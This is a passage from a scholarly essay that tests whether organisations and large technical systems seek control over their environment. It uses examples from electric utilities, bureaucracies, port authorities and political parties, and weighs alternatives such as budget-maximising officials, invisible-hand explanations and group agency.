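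The foundation survived without gaining much control over anything. Its leaders asked people what they would donate to and chose a mission to suit, which is closer to adapting to an environment than to controlling it. They also tried to shape public opinion. Dron describes how the foundation popularised the term "birth defects" and presented hundreds of very different conditions as one common, preventable problem. A charity that can change what its donors worry about has some control over its surroundings, but this foundation's donations stopped falling only after about seven years of publicity.

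### Giving control away

Studies of how organisations form ties tend to overlook how often they end them. General Motors took full ownership of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, in 1926, but spun off its parts business, Delphi, in 1999. The economists Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach followed 271 large acquisitions by American companies between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989, the buyers had disposed of almost 44 per cent of them, and were nearly four times as likely to dispose of a business outside their usual line as one within it. Many of these were failed attempts to diversify, but Kaplan and Weisbach judged that at least half of the sales they could classify were not failures.

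Many real port authorities have also stopped handling cargo themselves and lease their terminals to private companies. The World Bank's *Port Reform Toolkit* describes this landlord model as the dominant one among large and medium-sized ports.

A supporter of the control hypothesis could reply that giving up ownership need not mean giving up control. A landlord port can write its requirements into the lease. After General Motors spun off Delphi, its parts division, it could more easily threaten to buy parts elsewhere. It also took back Delphi's steering business and several plants in 2009, after Delphi had gone bankrupt.

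This reply is reasonable in particular cases, but if buying a supplier and selling it always both count as seeking control, no decision about ownership could count against the hypothesis. We would need to choose a measure of control beforehand, such as who sets the price or who can refuse a delivery, and then check whether the seller has more of it after the sale. Kaplan and Weisbach's count doesn't include such a measure, but it does show that a record of acquisitions alone would greatly exaggerate how much firms expand.

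Government agencies sometimes refuse offers of more control. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson described how J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, resisted for many years taking on drug enforcement, partly because he feared that it would corrupt his agents. Wilson thought that agency heads often prefer a clear task and few rivals to a larger domain, which doesn't fit well with the idea that officials always seek bigger budgets. Hoover liked power, but he seems to have thought that this duty would leave him with less control over his own organisation.

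The sociologist Neil Fligstein gave a similar account of business. In *The Transformation of Corporate Control* (1990), he followed the largest American firms over about a century and argued that their managers mainly wanted stability and most feared price wars, in which rivals undercut each other until some fail. The managers tried cartels, then mergers with competitors, then control of their supplies, then advertising and diversification. They usually changed method when the law or the market made the old one unworkable. After Congress tightened merger law in 1950, for example, many firms bought businesses in unrelated industries instead of buying competitors.

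Fligstein's managers do seek control over part of their environment, such as their rivals' prices. But they want only enough control to make the market predictable, and a truce among several firms may give them that without any of them growing at the others' expense. This is much more like a thermostat than a system that always seeks more control. We could test which description fits by looking at firms with secure markets and plenty of spare cash. If Fligstein is right, they should mostly leave their competitors and suppliers alone. If they keep taking over competitors and suppliers anyway, the control hypothesis would have more support, provided we could rule out managers who simply enjoy running a bigger company.

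### Managers who meant to do it

Even the favourable evidence comes mostly from decisions that somebody made on purpose. When a company buys its supplier, directors discuss the purchase beforehand, and the chief executive often says publicly that it will secure supplies. Resource dependence theory is largely about managers who notice that they depend on someone and try to do something about it. If those managers want control and get it, we can explain the result without supposing that the organisation as a whole has a goal.

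Astley and Van de Ven list a version of this problem among their field's standing debates when they ask whether organisational behaviour is mainly individual or collective action. There are at least two ways to argue that the organisation's purpose still matters.

One possibility is that the managers intended each purchase but not the whole sequence, because each purchase created the dependence that led to the next. This is quite plausible, but the studies that Drees and Heugens pooled mostly concern the link between dependence and particular arrangements. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same organisations through many purchases and sales and check whether each new dependence led to the next purchase.

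The other possibility is that the managers are replaceable. Perhaps anyone who ran a port with a failing railway would decide to buy it, in which case their intentions are real but explain little about why this port bought one and another didn't. We could test that by comparing how successive directors of one organisation responded to the same dependence. We can't run this test on the polio foundation, because O'Connor ran it from its creation until well after it changed its mission. Its history therefore doesn't show whether it would have looked for a new disease under a president who was content to declare success and close it.

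## Do large technical networks behave the same way?

No board of directors runs a whole electricity network. If a system can gain control of its surroundings without anyone intending it, such a network seems a more likely place to find this than a firm whose directors vote on each purchase.

*Networks of Power* (1983), by the historian Thomas Hughes, is the standard account of how such networks grow. It compares electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) writes that the parts of an electric power system include investment banks, regulators, university engineering departments and public opinion, as well as turbines and high-voltage lines. He calls the people who fit these parts together system builders. They include inventors, engineers, managers and financiers.

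### Filling the quiet hours

Early power companies could store very little electricity, so they needed enough generating plant to meet the year's highest demand, and they paid interest on all of it even when most of it stood idle. Load factor, the average output over a period divided by the highest output in that period, measures how fully a company uses its plant.

Suppose an electric company supplies offices that draw 100 kilowatts for eight hours a day and nothing otherwise. The company pays $20 a day in interest on each 100 kilowatts of generating plant. It could add a customer such as an ice factory that runs for eight hours at night, or it could add more offices with the same hours.

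| Customers | Highest demand | Average demand | Load factor | Interest per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 100 kW | 33 kW | 33% | 2.5 cents |
| Offices and ice factory | 100 kW | 67 kW | 67% | 1.25 cents |
| Offices and more offices | 200 kW | 67 kW | 33% | 2.5 cents |

The ice factory halves the interest per unit of electricity because it uses plant that would otherwise be idle. The extra offices buy as much electricity but need a second set of plant, so they don't reduce the interest per unit.

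*The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, an address to engineering students from around 1898 printed in Scientific American Supplement, gives load factors of about 7 per cent for a haberdasher, 25 per cent for a large dry goods store and 48 per cent for an all-night restaurant. If a company sold electricity at cost, the customer with the worst load factor would have to pay over four times as much per unit as the customer with the best. Some companies therefore charged less at certain hours and fitted meters with two dials.

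Neighbouring networks benefit from linking for the same reason. Suppose one town needs 100 megawatts in the evening and 60 in the morning, and a factory town nearby needs the reverse. They need 200 megawatts of generating capacity if they are separate, but only 160 if they are linked. Linked networks can also share different sources of power. By about 1930, the German utility RWE had connected coal-fired stations in the Rhineland with hydroelectric ones in the Alps. According to IFP's *How to Save America's Transmission System*, linked systems in the United States spanned thousands of miles by 1934, and by the 1960s most power companies belonged to one of a few such systems.

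Load factor therefore explains a good deal of growth without reference to control, and it also suggests where growth should stop. A company that wanted cheap, profitable power would turn away customers who cost too much to serve, whereas one that wanted control might take them anyway. The history of the American countryside fits the first description better. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, cite evidence that in the 1930s and 1940s power companies quickly connected wealthy farmers and densely populated districts but avoided poorer and more sparsely populated ones.

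### Bringing the outside in

One of Hughes's main examples of a system builder is Samuel Insull, who took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how he expanded it. Chicago had 20 competing suppliers when he arrived. By 1907 he had combined them into Commonwealth Edison, which had a virtual monopoly in the city. He also bought ever larger turbines, from 5 megawatts in 1905 to 208 in 1929, which made each unit of power cheaper. As the industry grew, managers like Insull gained the support of several outside groups:

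- Bankers profited from lending to an industry that needed so much plant. They helped to create holding companies, which owned many utilities and gave them access to money and expert managers.
- Manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse sold more equipment as the utilities expanded, and kept improving it.
- Universities, starting with MIT and Cornell, set up degrees in electrical engineering.
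- State commissions regulated the utilities, as Insull had been urging since 1898. He expected regulation to make a monopoly look legitimate, reassure investors and protect companies from cities that wanted to take them over.

In a 1987 chapter, *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems*, Hughes argued that growing systems gradually absorb parts of their environment and so remove sources of uncertainty. His book *American Genesis* describes how Henry Ford's car business came to include mines, blast furnaces and railways. *Momentum*, a short essay on Hughes's theory, uses the example of airlines, which depend on a city's airport, food suppliers, pilots' unions and the weather. Large companies, it notes, tend to buy their smaller suppliers and try to control their unions, but even a large airline cannot control the weather.

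This is very close to the pattern claim and to resource dependence theory's account of firms. But Hughes also wrote that a system ends where its operators' control ends. Under that definition, anything a utility gains control of becomes part of the system, so a system can grow only by gaining control of more things. If the boundary is instead fixed around Insull's company as it was in 1892, the question is what the company later determined outside that boundary.

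American electric utilities clearly gained control of their rivals by buying them. Their control over regulation is harder to judge. Hirsh and Sovacool write that the utilities "captured" the state commissions, which had few resources to match the companies' lawyers and consultants. But the price of a kilowatt-hour for American households fell from about 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money, and a fully independent commission might also have been satisfied with that.

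A better test of control is what happens when two sides want different things. Fuel and borrowing became much more expensive in the 1970s, and utilities had to ask for higher prices. In the 1980s, several state commissions refused to let them charge customers for the full cost of new nuclear plants. The utilities had less control over their regulators than it had seemed during the earlier decades of good relations. They probably also had less control than it seemed over the bankers, manufacturers and universities, who had helped them for their own reasons and later found plenty of work with the utilities' competitors.

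In London, local governments prevented this kind of absorption for decades. Hughes reports that early in the twentieth century, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply and 10 frequencies. From 1882, Parliament's electricity laws had protected the powers of parishes and counties, which could not have regulated or bought a utility that spread across their borders. British engineers and equipment were as good as anyone's, so poor technology doesn't explain the fragmentation.

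Linking London's suppliers would have saved money, as it had in Chicago, so the economic pressure was similar in both cities. The cities differed in whether people outside the system let it grow. Britain eventually got a national grid only because Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build one.

### Momentum

Hughes used the word "momentum" for a mature system's tendency to keep growing in the same direction. The system's mass consists of its machines, its organisations, and the people who have put their money or careers into them. He didn't think momentum made a system autonomous. People could still change its course, though it might take a catastrophe, an unforeseen event or a change of beliefs.

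Growth can also create problems whose solutions lead to more growth. Hughes uses the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that lags behind the rest. The magnetic compass became one during the nineteenth century, when shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed it. Guns could also fire farther by then, so a small error in direction mattered more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which works without magnetism. Nobody planned the whole sequence, although people solved each problem in it deliberately.

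Momentum differs from having a goal in what happens after a system is pushed off course. A goal-directed system tends to come back, while a heavy object is hard to divert but carries on in its new direction once diverted.

American electricity after 1978 looks more like the heavy object. Its old advantages had already begun to fade. The largest steam turbines had grown sixfold between 1950 and 1970, but according to IFP they have grown by only 30 per cent since, because bigger units broke down more often. An obscure part of a 1978 energy law encouraged small plants that produced both electricity and useful heat. These plants showed that other firms could generate power as cheaply as the utilities, which undermined the case for a monopoly. Congress let states open the transmission lines to competitors in 1992, and by September 2001, 23 states had passed laws allowing retail competition. Hirsh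 and Sovacool report that companies other than utilities controlled 1.5 per cent of generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 per cent in 2003.

The utilities resisted losing the old arrangement. In California, for instance, they won the right to charge customers for expensive plants that competition would make nearly worthless. This compensated them for the loss but did not restore the arrangement.

### Reverse adaptation

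In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to fit the available means. They come to value whatever their existing tools can do, whereas we usually expect people to choose a goal first and then look for tools to achieve it.

Winner listed five ways in which large technical systems seek control of their surroundings. They control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for a mission that suits their abilities, promote the needs that they serve, and find or create a crisis that justifies further expansion. The polio foundation's search for a new disease resembles the search for a mission, although the foundation had fundraisers and volunteers instead of machines.

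The sale of electricity shows how gradually purposes can change. If a cheap night rate leads an ice factory to run at night, the factory has changed its hours to suit the power station, but its purpose is still to make ice. If the utility then advertises electric heating because its power station is idle at night, it is creating a need to suit the station. If a government starts to treat rising electricity sales as progress in themselves, whatever people use the electricity for, selling more electricity has become a purpose in its own right.

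A network that can change what its customers want has a strong form of control over its environment. But reverse adaptation is hard to prove, because people also change their aims for good reasons when they see what a new tool can do. For example, hardly anyone wanted an electric refrigerator in 1880, but the later demand for them doesn't mean that power companies tricked people into wanting them.

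American electric utilities created a lot of demand, or at least benefited from it, but they couldn't keep it growing as fast once electricity became expensive. Consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1920 and 1973. When prices rose after 1973, consumption fell for a few years, and its growth averaged about 2.4 per cent a year over the next three decades.

### The technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist who became a professor of geology, applied similar ideas to the whole planet. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) gives that name to the network of the world's people and technological artefacts, including mobile phones, farm animals, schools, armies and nation states. He treats it as a physical system, meaning a collection of parts that uses energy and moves in an organised way, and compares it to the atmosphere and the biosphere. Nobody designed it, and he thinks it is largely beyond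 human control.

In 2014, Haff proposed six rules for how people and large technical systems affect each other:

1. Inaccessibility: the large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in it.
2. Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technical systems.
3. Control: a person cannot control a system that has more kinds of behaviour than the person has.
4. Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with things of roughly human size.
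5. Performance: most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going.
6. Provision: the technosphere must provide conditions in which most people can survive and work.

The first four rules describe a gap between large systems and the people inside them. A customer, for example, deals with an electricity network only on a human scale, through a switch, a bill or a meter reader. The customer can complain to the meter reader but not to the network. The last two rules explain why the network and its people still depend on each other. The network would stop if nobody maintained it, and the maintenance workers need food, housing and wages.

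Haff's 2023 account keeps the rules of performance and provision but makes provision sound less benign, since the technosphere now also "compels, constrains, or incentivizes" people to do their part. It adds a rule of agency, under which every system has an intrinsic purpose, to ensure its own survival. Haff cites his 2016 paper, *Purpose in the Anthropocene*, for this idea. This kind of purpose is a physical property of the whole system and doesn't imply consciousness or intention. A system needs energy to survive, so anything its parts do to obtain and use energy supports its purpose.

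This makes purpose very common. A candle flame uses energy, and its heat melts the wax that keeps it burning. By Haff's rule, the flame has the same intrinsic purpose as an entire civilisation. Haff is consistent, since he accepts that all physical systems share this purpose, but it doesn't distinguish the technosphere from a flame.

Haff predicts more specifically that the technosphere's energy use will tend to rise. One reason is positive feedback, since people use energy to make discoveries, some of which help them obtain more energy. He also argues that when energy is plentiful, there are more ways for a system to increase its energy use than to keep it at a fixed level. This is true, but there are also many ways to decrease it, so counting the possibilities doesn't show that energy use will rise unless something makes increases more likely than decreases. The feedback could do that,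 so his prediction may well be right, but the counting argument adds little support.

Even if he is right about energy, most of his rules concern the technosphere's effect on people, who are part of it. Making people work is therefore closer to regulating the system's own parts than to controlling its environment, such as the oceans, the air and wild animals. The technosphere has had an enormous effect on these, but that does not mean it controls them. For example, burning fossil fuels warms the climate without keeping it at any particular temperature.

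Jonathan Donges, Wolfgang Lucht and colleagues criticised Haff's theory in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017) for taking an extreme position on how little human intentions matter. Sustainable development assumes that societies can choose among possible futures, whereas Haff's technosphere develops largely regardless of what people choose. They suggested treating societies, technologies and the natural world as networks that evolve together, so that politics and technology can change each other. Haff responded that physical necessity limits what humanitarian principles can achieve.

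Haff is right that a theory can be unwelcome and still be true. But his argument that people lack control relies on Ashby's work on variety, which doesn't show that people must match all of a system's behaviour before they can change any of it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the main gases that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments ended nearly all production of them. Consistent with the rule of impotence, no single person could have done this, but governments did it together and on purpose.

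Haff proposes a short-term compromise in which people accept rising energy use and the technosphere directs it towards uses such as medicine and carbon capture. The technosphere can't negotiate, so governments and companies would have to carry out both sides of the compromise. That would be the kind of political choice that Donges and colleagues thought his theory left out.

### Which system?

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found in *High Variability Discourse in the History and Sociology of Large Technical Systems* that researchers who write about these systems rarely define "system" carefully. Joerges notes that they often equate a network with the company that runs it, such as the American telephone system with Bell, which leaves out the users and any equipment the company doesn't control. They attribute a system's growth to an inner dynamic in some passages and to the decisions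 of a few people in others. Joerges did not think this looseness was unique to the field and did not want to make an easy criticism of it, but it creates a serious problem for the control hypothesis.

If we define the American electricity system as the utility companies, it lost a lot of control over its surroundings after 1978. If we define it as the whole network of wires and generators, the new companies were just new parts, and the network kept growing. Someone who used the first definition for the years before 1978 and the second for the years after would never find a counterexample.

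### Networks that shrink

Hughes wrote mainly about how systems grow. Sovacool and colleagues add three phases for mature systems. In reconfiguration, the system adapts and the people who run it mostly keep control. In contestation, others challenge that control. In decline, the system carries less, serves a smaller area or provides worse service.

Streetcars declined quickly in American cities. In 1914 they provided all public transport there, but by 1937 only 4 per cent of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half had only buses. Around the time of the First World War, the streetcar companies had faced competition from jitneys, which were unlicensed taxis, and used the law to put most of them out of business. This attempt to control their surroundings succeeded, but it did not save the companies from buses or from private cars, whose number nearly tripled between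 1920 and 1929.

British coal production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, and the country's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024. In France, the railways' share of overland freight fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1920s to less than 40 per cent by the 1970s, as lorries took over.

South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, still controlled almost the whole network when Sovacool and colleagues wrote about it. But a government programme launched in 2011 had bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent projects. Eskom resisted by delaying the contracts to buy their power. It was seeking control in the ordinary sense, but we might expect a company to do that when its monopoly is under threat, whether or not systems in general have that tendency.

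The people who run a network may also deliberately give up some of its reach. Expansion made it easier for British electricity, gas and telephone operators to concentrate on large commercial customers and let go of less profitable ones. They asked poorer households for high deposits, or gave them prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the money ran out.

Sovacool and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their phases, so we can't use them to judge how common decline is. They also say that established systems have rarely disappeared completely over the past century. This supports Hughes's idea of momentum, but a network can survive for a very long time with much less control than it once had, as the French railways have.

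### Who did the steering?

In the networks that most clearly gained control over their surroundings, we can generally name the people who sought it. Insull merged Chicago's suppliers and campaigned for regulation. Ford wanted a secure supply of materials, so his company took over mines and railways. In South Africa, Eskom's managers delayed the contracts.

Insull's career is also a partial test of whether the network's growth depended on him. His holding companies collapsed in 1932, and he fled to Europe. Commonwealth Edison survived, and utilities across the country kept building larger plants for another forty years. The growth evidently didn't depend on Insull, but it still depended on managers who wanted bigger plants for much the same reasons he had. This leaves open whether the system adds anything to those reasons. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up many of the holding companies,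 so the industry's owners lost some of their control while the network kept growing.

Politicians also influenced these networks, though not always in the way they intended. The British Parliament kept London's electricity suppliers separate and later created the board that connected them. In 1978, the US Congress wanted to save energy, and probably few of its members expected their legislation to end a monopoly.

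The linked American grid is a good example of a result that nobody planned. Each company had good reasons to connect to its neighbours, and together they produced a network that covered much of the continent. The connections gave the companies more control over their surroundings in some ways, but also exposed them to failures elsewhere. In August 2003, a series of faults that began in Ohio spread through the grid and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

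## Are the members' own incentives enough to explain it?

A system's apparent aim may be only the sum of what its members do for their own reasons. The American grid suggests this strong alternative to the control hypothesis. If it is correct, a system-level goal adds nothing to the explanation.

### Plots and invisible hands

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and "who have planned and conspired to bring it about". Popper thought that conspiracies seldom succeed and that much of what happens in society is unintended. In one of his examples, which Big Think retells, house buyers push up prices, although none of them wants to pay more.

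The philosopher Charles Pigden objects in *Popper Revisited* that nobody holds the theory Popper attacked, since it says every event results from a successful plot. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to stop them, so they must believe plots can fail. Popper's argument therefore gives us no reason to dismiss any particular conspiracy. To rule out a hidden plan at the port authority, we would still have to read its letters and minutes.

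In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described explanations that show how something that looks designed could arise from the actions of people who had no such design in mind. He called them invisible-hand explanations, borrowing a phrase from Adam Smith. One of his examples is the economist Carl Menger's account of money. A fisherman who wants shoes accepts salt for his fish because more people will take salt than fish. Each person who does this makes salt easier to pass on, until everyone accepts it. This account doesn't assume that anyone invented money or that the market as a whole aimed to create it.

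Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed these explanations in a 1978 paper and again in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (1997). She distinguished aggregative explanations, which show how separate actions add up to a pattern, as with the salt, from evolutionary ones, which show why a pattern lasts once it exists. She argued that conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners rely on confusing the two. An institution can arise without a plan and still be useless. Similarly, explaining how the port authority's managers came to buy a railway would not show that the railway helps the port survive.

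An invisible-hand explanation has to include what each person wanted, what they knew, and how their choices produced the result. Saying that people had their reasons isn't enough, because people always have reasons.

### How to dredge too much

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked as an analyst in the US Department of Defense, tried to explain the behavior of government offices by the incentives of the people who work in them. He set out his model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*.

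The head of a government bureau may want a higher salary, a better reputation, more power, or an office that is easy to run. Niskanen assumed that all of these increase with the bureau's total budget, so the official tries to get the largest budget possible. The sponsor, usually a legislature, wants the bureau's service and will pay up to what the service is worth to it. In the model as Miller and Moe restate it in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), the official learns how much the sponsor would pay for each amount of service, but the sponsor doesn't know what the service costs. The official offers a fixed amount of service for a fixed budget, which the sponsor can only accept or reject.

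Suppose a ministry pays the port authority to dredge its channel. The numbers here come from Niskanen's example and are in thousands of dollars. The first day of dredging is worth about 200 to the ministry, and each further day is worth 1 less than the one before. Dredging crews charge about 75 a day at first, but they get scarcer as the port hires more of them, so each extra day raises the price of every day by 0.25.

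| Days of dredging | Worth to the ministry | Cost | Ministry's gain if it pays only the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,750 | 4,375 | 4,375 |
| 83⅓ | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 150 | 18,750 | 16,875 | 1,875 |
| 166⅔ | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |

The ministry would do best with about 83 days, but the port's director wants the largest budget that the ministry will accept and that will cover the work. The ministry will accept any offer that costs no more than it is worth, so the director asks for 19.4 million dollars and promises 167 days. If the director promised more days, the budget would no longer cover them.

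The last day of dredging adds about 158,000 dollars to the bill and is worth about 33,000 to the ministry. The ministry agrees because its only alternative is no dredging, and the gain from the early days offsets the loss on the later ones. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the port does too much dredging but does all of it at the lowest possible cost. Miller and Moe show that when costs and values follow straight lines like these, a bureau whose budget only just covers its costs produces exactly twice the best amount. Niskanen himself compared the bureau with a competitive industry, which would supply 100 days.

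The result is different if dredging is cheap. At a flat 50,000 dollars a day, the director would stop at 200 days, because another day would be worth nothing to the ministry. The port would get 20 million dollars for work that costs 10 million, and the director would have a strong reason not to disclose the difference.

Some of the behaviour this model predicts looks much like a search for control, although nobody in it wants control over the port's surroundings. Niskanen expected bureaus to promote demand for their services by talking of public "need" whatever the cost. He also expected them to favour mergers with similar bureaus and limits on new ones, so that sponsors have no alternative. Suppliers would help because they gain too. In his example, their surplus over the least they would accept is nearly three times what it would be if they sold to a competitive industry.

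The desire for a larger budget explains much of what the port authority did. The railway brought in more money, and a seat on the planning board made it easier for the authority to forecast more freight and ask for more dredging. Budget explains the safety rules less well, because a director who cared only about the budget would have no reason to take on drafting them unless the state paid for the work or the rules justified more spending.

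The model and the control hypothesis also lead to different predictions about whether a port authority would accept a large grant with strict conditions. Niskanen's official would take the money even if the ministry then made all the decisions, while an authority that sought control might refuse it.

### What officials want

Miller and Moe's main objection is that the model gives the legislature no active part. The legislature lists the most it would pay for each amount of service, and the bureau chooses from the list. Later in his book, Niskanen suggested that the committees in charge of a bureau tend to want more of its service than the legislature as a whole does. Miller and Moe reply that research on budgeting describes appropriations committees as frugal. When they gave the legislature an active part, whether officials who wanted the largest budget got too much depended on how the legislature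 supervised them. In the dredging example, a ministry that asked three other ports what they paid their crews could turn down the 167-day offer.

Niskanen changed his own model. His former student Weimer (2013) writes in an obituary, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, that Niskanen was troubled that the bureaus in his model usually produced too much but did so efficiently. In 1975 he assumed instead that officials want the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of the work. A private manager can take part of that gap as income, but civil service rules don't let an official do so, so the official takes it in other forms, such as not having to keep everyone fully employed. Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency.

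Tests have mostly gone against the original version of the model. If that version is right, a bureau whose service becomes cheaper should often expand the service so much that total spending rises. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, compared predictions of this kind with existing research on public services and found no support for them. Weimer calls the record mixed, partly because each test depends on assumptions about how the sponsor supervises the bureau. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, concludes that most tests have found that the model has limited validity.

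A study by Julie Dolan, reported in Government Executive (2002), compared the views of senior US federal executives and the public on government spending in 1996 and 1997. The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 government programmes, the environment and foreign aid. About 47 per cent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, but fewer than 10 per cent of the executives did. The executives also did not favour increases for their own agencies over other priorities.

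*Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) found that the heads of American state agencies ranged from minimizers to maximizers, with every kind in between. *From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling, 2020) analysed eight surveys covering about 9,500 state administrators between 1974 and 2008, and found that a notable number wanted neither their agency's budget nor the state's to grow. Governors, client groups, budget rules and the condition of public finances all affected who held this view.

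These are survey answers, and Arapis and Bowling acknowledge that administrators may request something different from what they prefer. An official who would be content with the present budget may still ask for more because everyone else does. But the surveys are good evidence that officials don't all want the same thing.

They don't refute the general claim that members' incentives explain what organisations do, since officials might respond to other incentives. But someone who names a new incentive whenever the last one fails can explain anything, and so can someone who counts both buying and selling a supplier as seeking control. Both sides therefore have to say beforehand what they expect.

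### Leaders who stay and farms that pollute

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels gave an older account of how members' interests can look like an organisation's will to survive. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats. He thought that if a few leaders came to dominate even these parties, which believed in democracy, the same would happen almost anywhere.

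A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials. They edit the newspapers, look after the money and learn the procedures, while most members rarely come to meetings. Many of the German officials had once been manual workers and did not want to go back. They therefore protected their positions, which meant protecting the party. Michels called the result the iron law of oligarchy.

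Michels's word "law" is too strong, because in *Union Democracy* (1956) Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two rival parties regularly voted each other out of office. Still, Michels explains quite well why an organisation might put its own survival first, without assuming the inner goals that Gall gave to systems. He is less helpful in explaining control over the environment, because the leaders he described gained control over their own members, and he thought they became timid towards the state, which could close the party down.

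Competition can also produce a result that is bad for every member. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one, a lake has a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. If every farm pays $300 a month for a filter, each earns $700.

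Then one owner switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 from his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other owner can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it they will be back to earning nothing. At that point an owner who turned the filter on again would pay $300 to gain $1, so the lake stays dirty even though all of them want it clean.

Alexander used Moloch as a figure of speech for this kind of trap and didn't think a real agent was behind it. His example is a problem for the control hypothesis. The farms affect the lake enormously, but their owners can no longer decide what happens to it. The owners could regain that ability by agreeing on a rule and fining anyone who broke it. They would then have a system-level goal, but only because they had met and chosen one.

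### Two yeses and a no

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have attitudes of its own, which we can't always infer from its members' attitudes. Suppose the port authority's three directors agree that it should buy the railway if, and only if, the railway is about to close and the port can afford it.

| | Is the railway about to close? | Can the port afford it? | Should the port buy it? |
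|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for buying the railway and rejects the purchase. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this is a general problem. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers for the group if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, counts all members equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

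The board could solve this by voting on each of the two conditions and letting the results decide the purchase. It will then buy the railway, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If we knew only what each director thought about buying it, we would predict the board's decision incorrectly.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the rival explanation, which just adds up what the members want. A more careful version can deal with it, because the directors' opinions on all three questions, together with the voting rule, fully determine the decision. Their incentives may matter too. If Director B badly wants to stop the purchase, B can vote that the railway isn't about to close, and the motion will fail.

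List and Pettit argue that a board that has to keep its decisions consistent over many years needs to reason as a body, so it makes sense to treat the board as an agent. They don't claim that a group's attitudes are independent of its members, and the board reasons by putting questions to its members and recording the answers. Their argument therefore supports group intentions better than it supports a purpose that nobody intends.

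### Whoever is in charge

Pettit and another philosopher, Frank Jackson, offered a different defence of higher-level explanations in the early 1990s. In an example of Pettit's, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule broke a particular bond in the glass, but if it had missed, another molecule would almost certainly have broken some bond, because the water was so hot. The temperature exerts no force beyond that of the molecules, but it makes a crack almost certain. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs for" the crack.

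Both explanations are useful. The molecule explains what happened in this flask, and the temperature explains what would have happened if the molecules had moved a little differently. Similarly, the minutes record which director proposed buying the railway, but they don't show that any director of a port with a failing railway would have proposed it.

Insull's career fits this well, since the American utilities kept growing after he was gone. If his personality had explained their growth, we would have expected it to end with him.

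Jackson and Pettit's argument shows that a higher-level cause can be informative, but the cause needn't be a goal. Large turbines made electricity cheaper for anyone who built them, which explains why it hardly mattered who was in charge. At a port, a budget that grows with the amount of dredging could also make it hardly matter who is in charge. To support the control hypothesis, we would need to find that each new set of managers ended up pursuing control itself, even when their incentives favored something else.

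### A map with no navigator

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2010) offers a way to tell which systems have goals of their own. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* contrasts systems whose parts merely respond to their local conditions with systems that steer by a model of themselves and their surroundings.

A termite colony is self-organising. It builds elaborate structures and stores food, but each termite reacts only to what is nearby, and nothing in the colony contains a plan. Information about the whole group can still guide its members. When food runs short, the cells of a slime mould release a chemical, and each cell moves towards higher concentrations of it. The cells gather in one place, although no cell stores the others' locations.

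Ismael's example of a self-governing system is a ship with a map. The crew take readings and someone marks the ship's position. The officers compare the position with the destination, give orders, and take new readings after the ship has moved. She supposes that no one, not even the captain, has the whole plan in mind. Each person follows a simple script, and the information comes together only on the map.

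A self-organising system tends to respond the same way to the same conditions and changes its responses slowly, whereas a self-governing one can change course as soon as its map shows that it is in a new position. Outsiders also have to deal with the two differently. If a legislature wants Walmart to stop selling bullets, it can order the head office to remove them from every shop, but a free market has no head office to receive such an order.

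Ismael therefore thinks that talk of goals is literally true of self-governing systems and at best a useful way to describe markets and termites. She disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sees no sharp line between the two. She accepts that real organisations mix both kinds of order, and that self-organisation should be our default explanation for behaviour in nature that looks purposeful.

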